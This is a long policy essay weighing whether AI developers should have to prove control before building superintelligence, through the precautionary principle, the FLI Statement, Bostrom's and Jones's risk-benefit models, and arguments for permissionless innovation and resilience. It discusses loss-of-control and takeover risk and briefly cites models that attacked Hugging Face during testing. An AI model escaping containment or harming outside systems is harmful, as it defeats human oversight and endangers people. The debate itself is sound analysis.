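These proposals are based on the precautionary principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums up as "better safe than sorry". The principle has weak and strong forms, and the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992, contains a weak one. It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Applied to AI, this form would allow a government to impose safety rules while scientists still disagreed about the danger, but it would not require the government to do so or developers to prove anything.

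SEHN's *Wingspread Statement*, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists agreed on in 1998, is stronger. It says that people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. Requiring developers to prove control before they train is a strong precautionary rule of this kind.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against unproven risks forbids every option. Stopping AI, for example, might delay a cure for cancer. If anyone who proposes a risky course must first prove it harmless, people who want to stop AI must also prove that stopping is harmless.

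Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replied that the principle presumes a seriously threatening activity needs regulation and makes the activity's proponent overcome that presumption. It doesn't require anyone to eliminate all risk. The proponent could overcome the presumption by proving that the benefits outweigh the costs, much as a drug company does. Sachs would not apply the principle to every risk, and thought it most useful where the size or likelihood of a harm is very uncertain. AI catastrophe fits that description.

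His own example was the American chemicals law of 1976, which required the government to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it, and did not require routine risk assessment. Companies often don't collect evidence they don't need to sell a product, and in 2011 basic toxicity data were still missing for the vast majority of chemicals in cookware, toys and food packaging.

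A more exact version of precaution uses the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following this rule everywhere would be absurdly timid. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would therefore use it only when four conditions hold: nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities, the decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the feared outcomes are realistic.

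Extinction is unacceptable, and its probability is in dispute. But someone with a fatal illness that advanced AI might cure cares a great deal about the gains, and sceptics deny that extinction by AI is realistic. So Gardiner's rule is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already accept most of the case for stopping.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The view reached its widest audience on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence. The Statement would prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

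Hinton, Bengio and the AI researcher Stuart Russell signed the call for a prohibition, as did people who agree on little else, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute, also lists Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates among more than 50,000 signatories. By June 2026 the institute reported 134,015.

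The signatories don't all describe the Statement the same way. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The text partly supports both descriptions, because it would prohibit development from the start but includes conditions for lifting the prohibition.

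Those conditions are hard to apply. The Statement doesn't say who would decide that a consensus exists, or how low the risk would have to be. A developer also can't prove public buy-in with a safety case. A company could satisfy every scientist and still have to wait because the public did not want superintelligence at all.

The prohibition also depends on how superintelligence is defined. The Statement's preamble describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release says "most cognitive tasks". Ball thought any legal definition would cover systems that people want. He imagined a model that had solved the great open problems of mathematics, sped up many sciences and surpassed every lawyer and programmer, without threatening anyone. Tegmark replied that a law needn't define superintelligence. It could require developers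 to show that a powerful system will not help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government, and leave the companies to work out how to show this.

That would be a licensing system, as Ball remarked. Unlike the Statement, it would cover any sufficiently dangerous model, including ones well short of superintelligence, and would let a developer qualify without a worldwide scientific consensus or a vote of public confidence.

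### What a developer would have to prove

"Prove that it is safe" can mean, among other things, proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Statement's demand for a scientific consensus is close to this standard, since it sets no number and requires informed judges to be convinced. The standard may be too lax for extinction, even though it sounds very strict. Suppose a panel of experts is 99% sure that a developer can control its model and considers the remaining doubt unreasonable. The panel would find the standard met, but a 1% chance of losing control is 1,000 times the limit that Wasil and colleagues suggested.

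A stated limit avoids that problem. Russell would accept an extinction risk of about one in 100 million, comparable to the risk from an asteroid, according to Koch, *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*. He would require developers to prove that they meet this limit before deployment, though others want that proof earlier. If a chief executive puts the risk at one in 10, that is ten million times Russell's limit. Ball, who opposes the Statement, put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Even that low estimate is ten times the limit suggested by Wasil and colleagues and 10,000 times Russell's.

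A rule needs both a limit on risk and a standard of proof for showing that the risk is below that limit. A regulator could require proof beyond reasonable doubt that the chance of losing control is below 1 in 100,000. Without the standard of proof, a developer could meet the limit with an optimistic guess.

The most extreme demand is for no risk at all. Altman's reported remark that no gamble with humanity is acceptable implies this demand, but few campaigners defend it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz signed the Statement and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* he wants the risk to be very low, "not zero". A general rule of zero risk would forbid flying, medicine and nuclear power. A rule that covered only extinction would still be impossible to follow, because humanity could also die out without AI, in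 a pandemic or a nuclear war.

Counting the risks of inaction rules out a demand for zero risk, but it still allows a strict limit, which is that AI should not add more extinction risk than it removes. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction this century is 0.1% without superintelligence. Building it would halve that chance to 0.05%, by helping people prevent pandemics and wars, but would add a 1% chance of extinction by AI. The total would rise to about 1.05%, so anyone who wanted to minimise the chance of extinction would refuse to build it. They should build it if the risk from AI itself fell below 0.05%.

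That calculation leaves out people who would die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. Tegmark thinks the loss from waiting is small, because controllable tools can supply most of the benefits. His examples are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and self-driving cars, which he believes could save more than a million lives a year. He would rather have superintelligence safely in 20 years than race to build it in three.

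### Whether the demand is a ban under another name

A rule that allows training only after a developer proves control has the same effect as a ban if no developer can meet the standard. Ball raised a version of this objection, saying that nobody can prove a negative and that aviation regulators don't ask a manufacturer to prove that its plane will never crash. They ask for evidence about particular parts, such as the metal in a turbine blade. A general-purpose AI system has no equally clear list of parts to check. The objection is a good reason not to demand certainty, but a limit on the probability of failure doesn't require anyone to prove a negative.

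Ball's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that a ban on building superintelligence would block the research needed to lift the ban. To find out whether superintelligence is safe, he said, "You have to actually build the thing to some extent" and study it under restrictions. If governments exempted one approved group, that group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which could be dangerous too. Ball was worried by the "until proven safe" part of the Statement, and wrote that he would have stayed silent if it had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI, because he had assumed the authors included that part to win over people like Ball.

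Some people who hold this view accept the ban. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever strictly prove a superintelligence safe, and would still forbid building one until the risk is very low. Miotti and Wasil expected some companies to have to find new ways of building AI before they could satisfy a regulator. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban in Congress. A more conventional source, the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency, NIST, also says that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should cease until people can manage them, as Wasil and colleagues note.

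Others would make the standard depend on what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues want requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain levels of ability and relax if progress is slow, with little paperwork for small, predictable models. A developer can argue that a weak model is safe by showing that it lacks dangerous abilities, with a margin for abilities the tests may have missed, and most models could pass this test. That argument fails for stronger models, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that developers may eventually need mathematical models and formal proofs instead. Whether anyone can supply such evidence for a powerful model is disputed.

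A sliding standard therefore answers the objection for most AI but not for the most powerful systems. Bengio and colleagues accept this and want governments to be ready to halt development of systems that could escape human control until adequate protections exist. They differ from supporters of an outright ban mainly because they would let developers keep building until systems reach that point, so the research Ball was worried about could continue on weaker models.

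Supporters also hope the rule would speed up safety research. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers might compete to produce the best safety cases. Tegmark compared this to drug companies racing to be first with a medicine that passes its trials, and estimated that the leading AI companies spend only about 1% of their budgets on safety. But drug companies pay for trials because they know some drugs pass. An AI developer would have the same incentive only if it believed it could meet the standard, so a regulator that wants the research has to say in advance what evidence it would accept.

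## The view that a chance of catastrophe can be worth taking

Some people accept that advanced AI might kill everyone and would still build it if the likely benefits were large enough. They reason from expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Superintelligence might cure diseases, reverse ageing, raise incomes and help prevent wars and pandemics. About 170,000 people die every day, so if AI could save many of them, refusing all risk would also lead to deaths. The proposed FRONTIER Act includes a test that weighs AI's benefits against its risks.

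The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out the argument in the most detail. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on building superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom writes that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since everyone now alive will otherwise die of other causes. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it than like Russian roulette, to which other writers have compared it.

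### The break-even rule

Suppose people now have 40 more years to live on average, which is Bostrom's rough figure for the world. Building superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, and otherwise gives people *L* more years. Their life expectancy if someone builds it is (1 − *x*)*L*. The gamble raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*)*L* > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/*L*.

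If success would raise people's remaining life from 40 years to 80, the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe is 1 − 40/80, or 50%. Bostrom's main example uses 1,400 years, which gives a limit of 97.1%. He bases that figure on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. Someone who always faced that rate would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

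This rule is the earlier formula for approving a model, *B*/(*B* + *H*), measured in years of life. The loss from a dangerous model, *H*, is 40 years per person, and the loss from blocking a safe one, *B*, is *L* − 40. Someone can therefore agree with Hubinger about the danger and still want to go ahead, because under this rule a 10% chance of death is worth taking if success adds more than about four and a half years to the average life.

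However, breaking even is only a weak reason to take a gamble. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, although the rule rates accepting and declining equally.

### Launching now or later

A developer can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. Bostrom models this choice by giving everyone a 2.5% yearly chance of dying before launch (1/40) and about 0.07% after a successful one. The risk from AI falls by a fixed fraction each year. Waiting is worthwhile while the yearly fall in that risk outweighs the chance of dying before the launch. Rearranging his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

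(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the death rate now, *m*₁ is the death rate after success and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch once it reaches about 19%. If it halves every year, they should wait until it is about 3%.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
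| None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when safety progress is fairly slow. If progress is fast, the work is soon done, and if there is none, waiting achieves nothing.

Bostrom then values each future year 3% less than the one before, which makes people more cautious. If safety work achieves nothing, a 50% risk is then never worth taking, but it becomes worth taking again if life after success is also twice as good. He also adds a version in which each extra year of life is worth a little less than the last. In that version, if the risk starts at 50% or more and falls by 10% a year, people should launch when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21%.

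### A short pause at the end

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for a year, and then much more slowly. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which would roughly halve the risk. A longer pause would add too little safety to justify the deaths of people who died waiting.

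If the technology is still years away, it is often best in the model to reach it sooner and then pause. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is nearly the opposite of requiring proof of control before training. He thinks that allowing deployment only after a system meets safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that regulators would struggle to write precise enough criteria.

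The late pause depends on keeping the finished system contained. In Bostrom's model, AI can cause extinction only at launch. He considers a higher death rate during the pause, from new weapons or war, but not a system that escapes while researchers are studying it. If a superintelligence could cause harm outside the company during testing, as the models that attacked Hugging Face did, rushing to build one to study it would be much less attractive.

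Pauses can also go wrong in ways the model leaves out. Bostrom worries that an early pause could discredit later ones, push development into military programmes or less careful countries, or become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to give up some of its lead to work on safety, but notes that any lead is now only a few months.

He draws no policy conclusion from the numbers alone. His paper considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves out unusual questions, such as whether AI systems could have moral status.

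### How much risk extra income is worth

Bostrom's argument depends mostly on longer life, while the Stanford economist Charles Jones began with income. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagined an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year of use but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. At a yearly risk of 1%, using the AI for the first year therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and brings a gain of 10%. People should stop using it when they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the cost then equals the gain. If the yearly risk were 2%, the first year's cost would be 12%, and people should not use the AI at all.

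How soon people should stop using the AI depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, which economists often measure with a number called γ (gamma). At γ = 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. People should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, each doubling adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before. People should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

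Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and life expectancy stays the same or doubles. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking in each case.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, 200-year lives | Infinite income, same lifespan | Infinite income, 200-year lives |
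|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2, even infinite income justifies at most a 7.1% risk, because wellbeing has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, the average American is at 6 and the ceiling is 7, so infinite income would justify at most a one in seven chance of death. Ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, which halves that limit to 7.1%. At γ = 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite income, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

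The ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer lives, because an extra year of life is worth about as much as any other year. Jones uses a discount rate of 1%, and a 1% death rate reduces the value of the future by another 1% a year. A life with constant wellbeing is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of present wellbeing. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth about the same as a certain 50, so longer life alone justifies a risk of up to 25%. Extra income adds only a few percentage points. Without discounting, doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%, as in the simple break-even rule.

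Anyone who would take a 10% or greater risk of catastrophe mainly for economic growth needs to believe that extra income keeps most of its value as people get richer. The case for taking such a risk is much stronger if AI would greatly extend life.

### Spending money to reduce the risk

Jones left safety spending out of those models. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) examines that spending and assumes that somebody will build advanced AI.

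American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. In his main example, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, at most half of which could be removed by spending money. He also assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. On these figures, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for a decade.

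The assumptions about how well spending reduces the risk are guesses, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, or almost $7,000 a year for each American. It was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or spending barely reduced it, and at least 1% of GDP in about two-thirds.

This reasoning leaves out future generations. Placing a high value on life can justify risking catastrophe for AI's benefits, but it can also justify first spending enormous sums to make catastrophe less likely. A developer that defends a 10% risk by pointing to the lives AI would save has to explain why it isn't spending far more on reducing that risk.

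### The argument from future generations

Bostrom himself made one of the best-known arguments for putting safety before speed, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He pointed out that advanced technology could support a vast number of happy people across the reachable universe. Because extinction would lose all of those possible lives and each year of delay only some, he concluded that standard utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, should try to maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace.

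Suppose, for example, that humanity could flourish for a billion years. A one-year delay would shorten that future by a billionth, while reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it in expectation. The reduction would therefore be worth a delay of up to ten million years.

In practice the delay would be shorter, because humanity could die out from something else while it waited. Suppose the risk from other causes is 0.1% a year and superintelligence would remove it. If the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, humanity is most likely to survive if it waits about 22 years, until the AI risk is just under 1%. Under Bostrom's 2026 model, with the same starting risk and safety progress, people should launch superintelligence at once. At today's death rate, about 1.4 billion people would die during those 22 years.

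Caring about humanity's survival does not rule out accepting some risk. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole to take, and that selfish decision-makers should accept more. Better safety techniques therefore might not lower extinction risk if they encourage selfish decision-makers to launch earlier.

Jones found that caring more about the future can increase the acceptable risk if AI doubles lifespans, because everyone born later benefits as well. With infinite income and γ = 2, discounting the future very little raises the limit from 30% to 91%. If AI doesn't lengthen life, the same change lowers the limit from 7.1% to 3.1%. But Jones was comparing AI now with no AI ever. If people could build a safer system 20 years later, future generations would still get longer lives, and the argument for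 taking the risk now would be much weaker.

Shulman and Thornley object in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the argument for waiting would justify reducing extinction risk even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices, and that democratic governments therefore can't base policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

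### Whose lives count

In the comments on Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not, all things considered, endorse a view that counted only existing people. He thought this view could be one part of a better one, and that governments come closer to it than to equal concern for everyone who might ever live. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

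The critic is right about that, and even a little concern for future people lowers the break-even risk. Suppose success would give people 80 more years of life instead of 40, and later generations would do equally well if humanity waited. Counting one future generation of the same size, with 73-year lives, lowers the break-even risk from 50% to 26%, and counting ten lowers it to about 5%.

People alive today also have different interests. If success would leave everyone with 80 more years to live, a young adult who already expects 60 should accept at most a 25% risk, while an old person who expects eight should accept up to 90%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and would consider giving extra weight to people who are worse off. But people's opinions don't always match their interests. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström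 was 58 when he wrote in *full speed ahead* that he found the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Nobody could opt out of this gamble the way a patient can refuse surgery.

The average can also rise even if most people die. If AI killed 97% of people and the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, which is more than 40. Jones's models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he acknowledges that many people would disagree. Treating extinction as worse would lower his limits on acceptable risk.

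### Whether the benefits would arrive

The break-even rule is very sensitive to small chances of enormous benefits. Suppose that, if AI does not kill everyone, there is a 1% chance that people live for 1,400 years and a 99% chance that they live for 40, as before. The average is 53.6 years, so a 25% chance of extinction would be acceptable under the rule. Most people would want better evidence of a cure for ageing before accepting that risk.

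One reply is to give less value to years far beyond a normal lifespan. When Bostrom applies a measure of this from health economics to the simple rule, the limits fall only from 50% to 40% for 80 years, and from 97% to 93% for 1,400. They fall further if years after about 70 add almost nothing. Bostrom thinks people find that idea plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

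People might also get many of the benefits without superintelligence, as Tegmark expects. Bostrom agrees that an independent breakthrough in ageing would greatly reduce the number of deaths caused by waiting. If medicine were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years. Waiting that long would then lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now. Supporters of an early launch therefore need to show that superintelligence would extend lives and that nothing safer would do so soon.

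### Whether waiting would lower the risk

Bostrom's waiting times depend on how fast safety research reduces the chance of extinction, and nobody has a reliable figure for that rate. Jones's growth models left out waiting, although he wrote that it might be best to delay until people couldn't reduce the risk any further. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added the option of pausing for safety work. A correction to the code in August 2025 revealed some cases in which a pause was the best choice.

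Supporters of moving quickly can reply that the most useful safety work needs stronger models, as Pachocki has argued. That is a reason to build models strong enough to learn from, but not to deploy them before the research is finished. If researchers found that the risk was still falling quickly, Bostrom's own model would imply that they should keep waiting.

Even then, he would not require proof of control. In a version of his model with safety tests, people start out assigning equal probability to seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%. The tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the scenario with the 1.3-year pause, adding this uncertainty and the tests leads to a launch after about five years on average, with an average extinction risk of 21%. A developer with the same evidence would fall far short of meeting a regulator's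 requirement to prove control.

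## The view that restrictions, not development, need to be justified

Others think that whoever wants to restrict a technology should have to justify the restriction, and that requiring developers to prove control puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

### Permissionless innovation

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer is the best-known advocate of "permissionless innovation". In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), he defines it as a general freedom to experiment with new technologies and business models. Inventors may go ahead unless somebody makes "a compelling case" that the invention will seriously harm society, and people can deal with any problems later. This puts the burden of proof on those who want precautionary rules.

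Thierer's main reason for requiring restrictions to be justified is that the losses from blocking an invention are real but hard to see. People harmed by a dangerous product know who they are and can complain, but people who would have been helped by a product that a regulator stopped never find out. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) lists missing products, higher prices, slower growth and fewer jobs among these hidden losses. Thierer adds that engineers learn to improve a technology partly by using it. He cites a history according to which regulation "clobbered the learning curve" of American nuclear power and advanced aviation, the same two industries that supporters of a numerical risk limit hold up as models.

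*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* applies this reasoning to frontier models. Delaying a model could do more harm than delaying a medicine, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. But a flaw in a model used across the economy could also do more harm than a bad medicine.

Thierer would accept some advance regulation where a harm is "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic". Governments already restrict uranium and bazookas, and in 2023 he thought autonomous weapons might also qualify. Extinction by AI would be irreversible and catastrophic, but critics of AI would also have to show that the threat is immediate. In a table of cases where precaution might make sense, Thierer also lists harms that are "highly probable". A 10% chance of extinction within a decade isn't highly probable, so a strict reading would let a developer take that risk. The same reading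 would require governments to sell uranium to anyone who probably wouldn't build a bomb.

He opposes a ban on superintelligence. With Nicholas Thielman, he wrote the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which calls the bill a plan for "comprehensive government control" over AI and advanced computing.

### AI as normal technology

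The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also oppose most limits on development, but their argument starts from how technology spreads. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and reject the idea of an impending, uncontrollable superintelligence. They argue that a new ability has little economic effect until companies have built products around it, reorganised their work and satisfied regulators, which takes years and gives society time to adapt.

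Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that attackers don't have to reorganise a company to do harm. For deliberate misuse, their argument depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and they think it can help defenders more if governments and companies invest enough.

They call catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But measuring the asteroid could not cause an impact, whereas AI developers would gather some of their evidence by building the systems that might be dangerous.

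Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to settle the controversy.

In November 2026, while announcing a new research organisation, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI "transformative", expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI's effects arrive.

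Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. One believes that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, a view they attribute to many AI chief executives and to some of the industry's strongest critics. The other treats existing institutions as fixed and wants technology to fit them. For example, the first group predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster. They grant that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

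Narayanan and Kapoor's case against limits depends on how fast AI spreads, not on how large its eventual effects are, so it largely holds even if AI is transformative. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, and they named the adoption rate as a key measure to watch. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) provides some evidence against them, reporting that AI is "rapidly becoming integral" to critical infrastructure in the United States and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

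### Resilience in place of limits

Kapoor and his co-authors want AI policy to make resilience central, meaning the capacity of a system to withstand harm and recover from it. A government builds resilience in advance, without having to predict which model will cause harm.

The Knight Institute essay would put the main defences against misuse outside the model. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work without that distinction, and they also work against human fraudsters. For biological attacks, the essay recommends better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking of dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. For cyberattacks, it recommends giving schools, hospitals and power grids the kind of AI-assisted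 security testing that technology companies already use.

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rivals to match the leading models within months. A country that relied on keeping powerful AI scarce would be poorly protected when someone stole a model or found a cheaper way to train one.

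Supporters of prior proof can accept many of these measures, including early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They are likely to resist others, such as encouraging companies to release open models. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open releases could make a superintelligence harder to control. They cautiously recommend such releases for now and want governments to be ready to change course, though nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

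Resilience also needs a competent government. Legislators have to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities have to act on the advice they get. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record "underwhelming" and warn that, if it doesn't improve, politicians will be forced into harsher, less effective measures. Anyone choosing a policy now therefore has to compare an approval rule with the resilience governments are likely to deliver, which may be much less than these authors recommend.

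### What prior approval would cost

Critics of prior approval expect it to concentrate power in a few firms. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of getting a model approved much more easily than a startup can. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if most products rely on the same few models, one flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers would also have the deep access to leading models that some safety work needs.

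A related worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. According to AEI, economists were less surprised than most people when Altman asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023, because established firms can benefit from rules that keep competitors out. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, fears that politicians could instead use the approval process to punish companies they dislike. It thinks the danger is greater for AI than for drugs because people use AI to express themselves.

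A rule that covered only the largest training runs, as Bengio and colleagues propose, would spare most startups. It would do less to prevent regulatory capture, because a regulator that oversees only a few very rich companies, and depends on them for expertise, may be easier to influence.

Approval rules can also fix categories before anyone understands the danger. If a law labels all AI in insurance "high-risk", it treats a program that reads scanned forms like one that decides claims. If the law recognises only fully automated decisions and human ones, companies have little reason to develop forms of oversight in between. An article in Lawfare argues that lawmakers who act quickly tend to get such details wrong, and that their mistakes outlast the technology. Carpenter and Ezell conclude in *An FDA for AI?* that drug-style approval would be a poor fit for frontier AI if governments applied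 it simplistically.

The Lawfare article recommends limiting how long a rule lasts, which would also make an early approval rule less dangerous. Waiting has risks too, because a government needs time to hire experts and learn how to judge evidence. *Radical Optionality* argues that building this capacity will take years and that starting after transformative AI has arrived would be too late. A government could start hiring now and leave the detailed rules until later.

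Kapoor and Narayanan cite the American government's limits on exporting encryption software as a restriction that failed. The government also wanted a way to read private messages. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The case supports their view that early restrictions can be harmful mistakes, but it also shows that a government can reverse them.

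They would require a stronger justification for a restriction the more it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law. A law requiring developers to prove control would certainly act on predicted harm. It would burden people who are not directly responsible if the danger is misuse by criminals, but not if the danger is loss of control, because the developer itself creates that risk. It would not bypass the normal process if a legislature passed it in the ordinary way. By their own criteria, such a law needs less justification when it deals with loss of control than when it deals with misuse.

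### Making developers pay for harm

If developers don't need permission, they need some other reason to be careful. Kolt (2024) points out that organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm it causes. Liability is meant to change that by making them pay for harm after it occurs. It also suits Thierer's approach, since he prefers enforcing existing law, especially the common law, to requiring permission in advance.

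Under an ordinary negligence rule, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when there is no agreed standard of care for frontier models. Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm its model causes however careful it was. This gives it a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent, without a regulator having to identify the precaution. For example, spending $1 billion to remove a 1% chance of $200 billion in damage would save the developer an average of $2 billion in liability.

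Victims would still have to prove that the model caused their loss, which is hard if an attacker used several models. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this problem and worry that liability could discourage useful development. They prefer liability to approval in advance but put more weight on resilience.

Liability works worst for the largest harms. Ball conceded to Tegmark that it is useless after extinction, but it also starts to fail for harms well short of extinction. Suppose a company worth $500 billion builds a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $50 million, and it would refuse to spend $100 million on a precaution that eliminated the risk.

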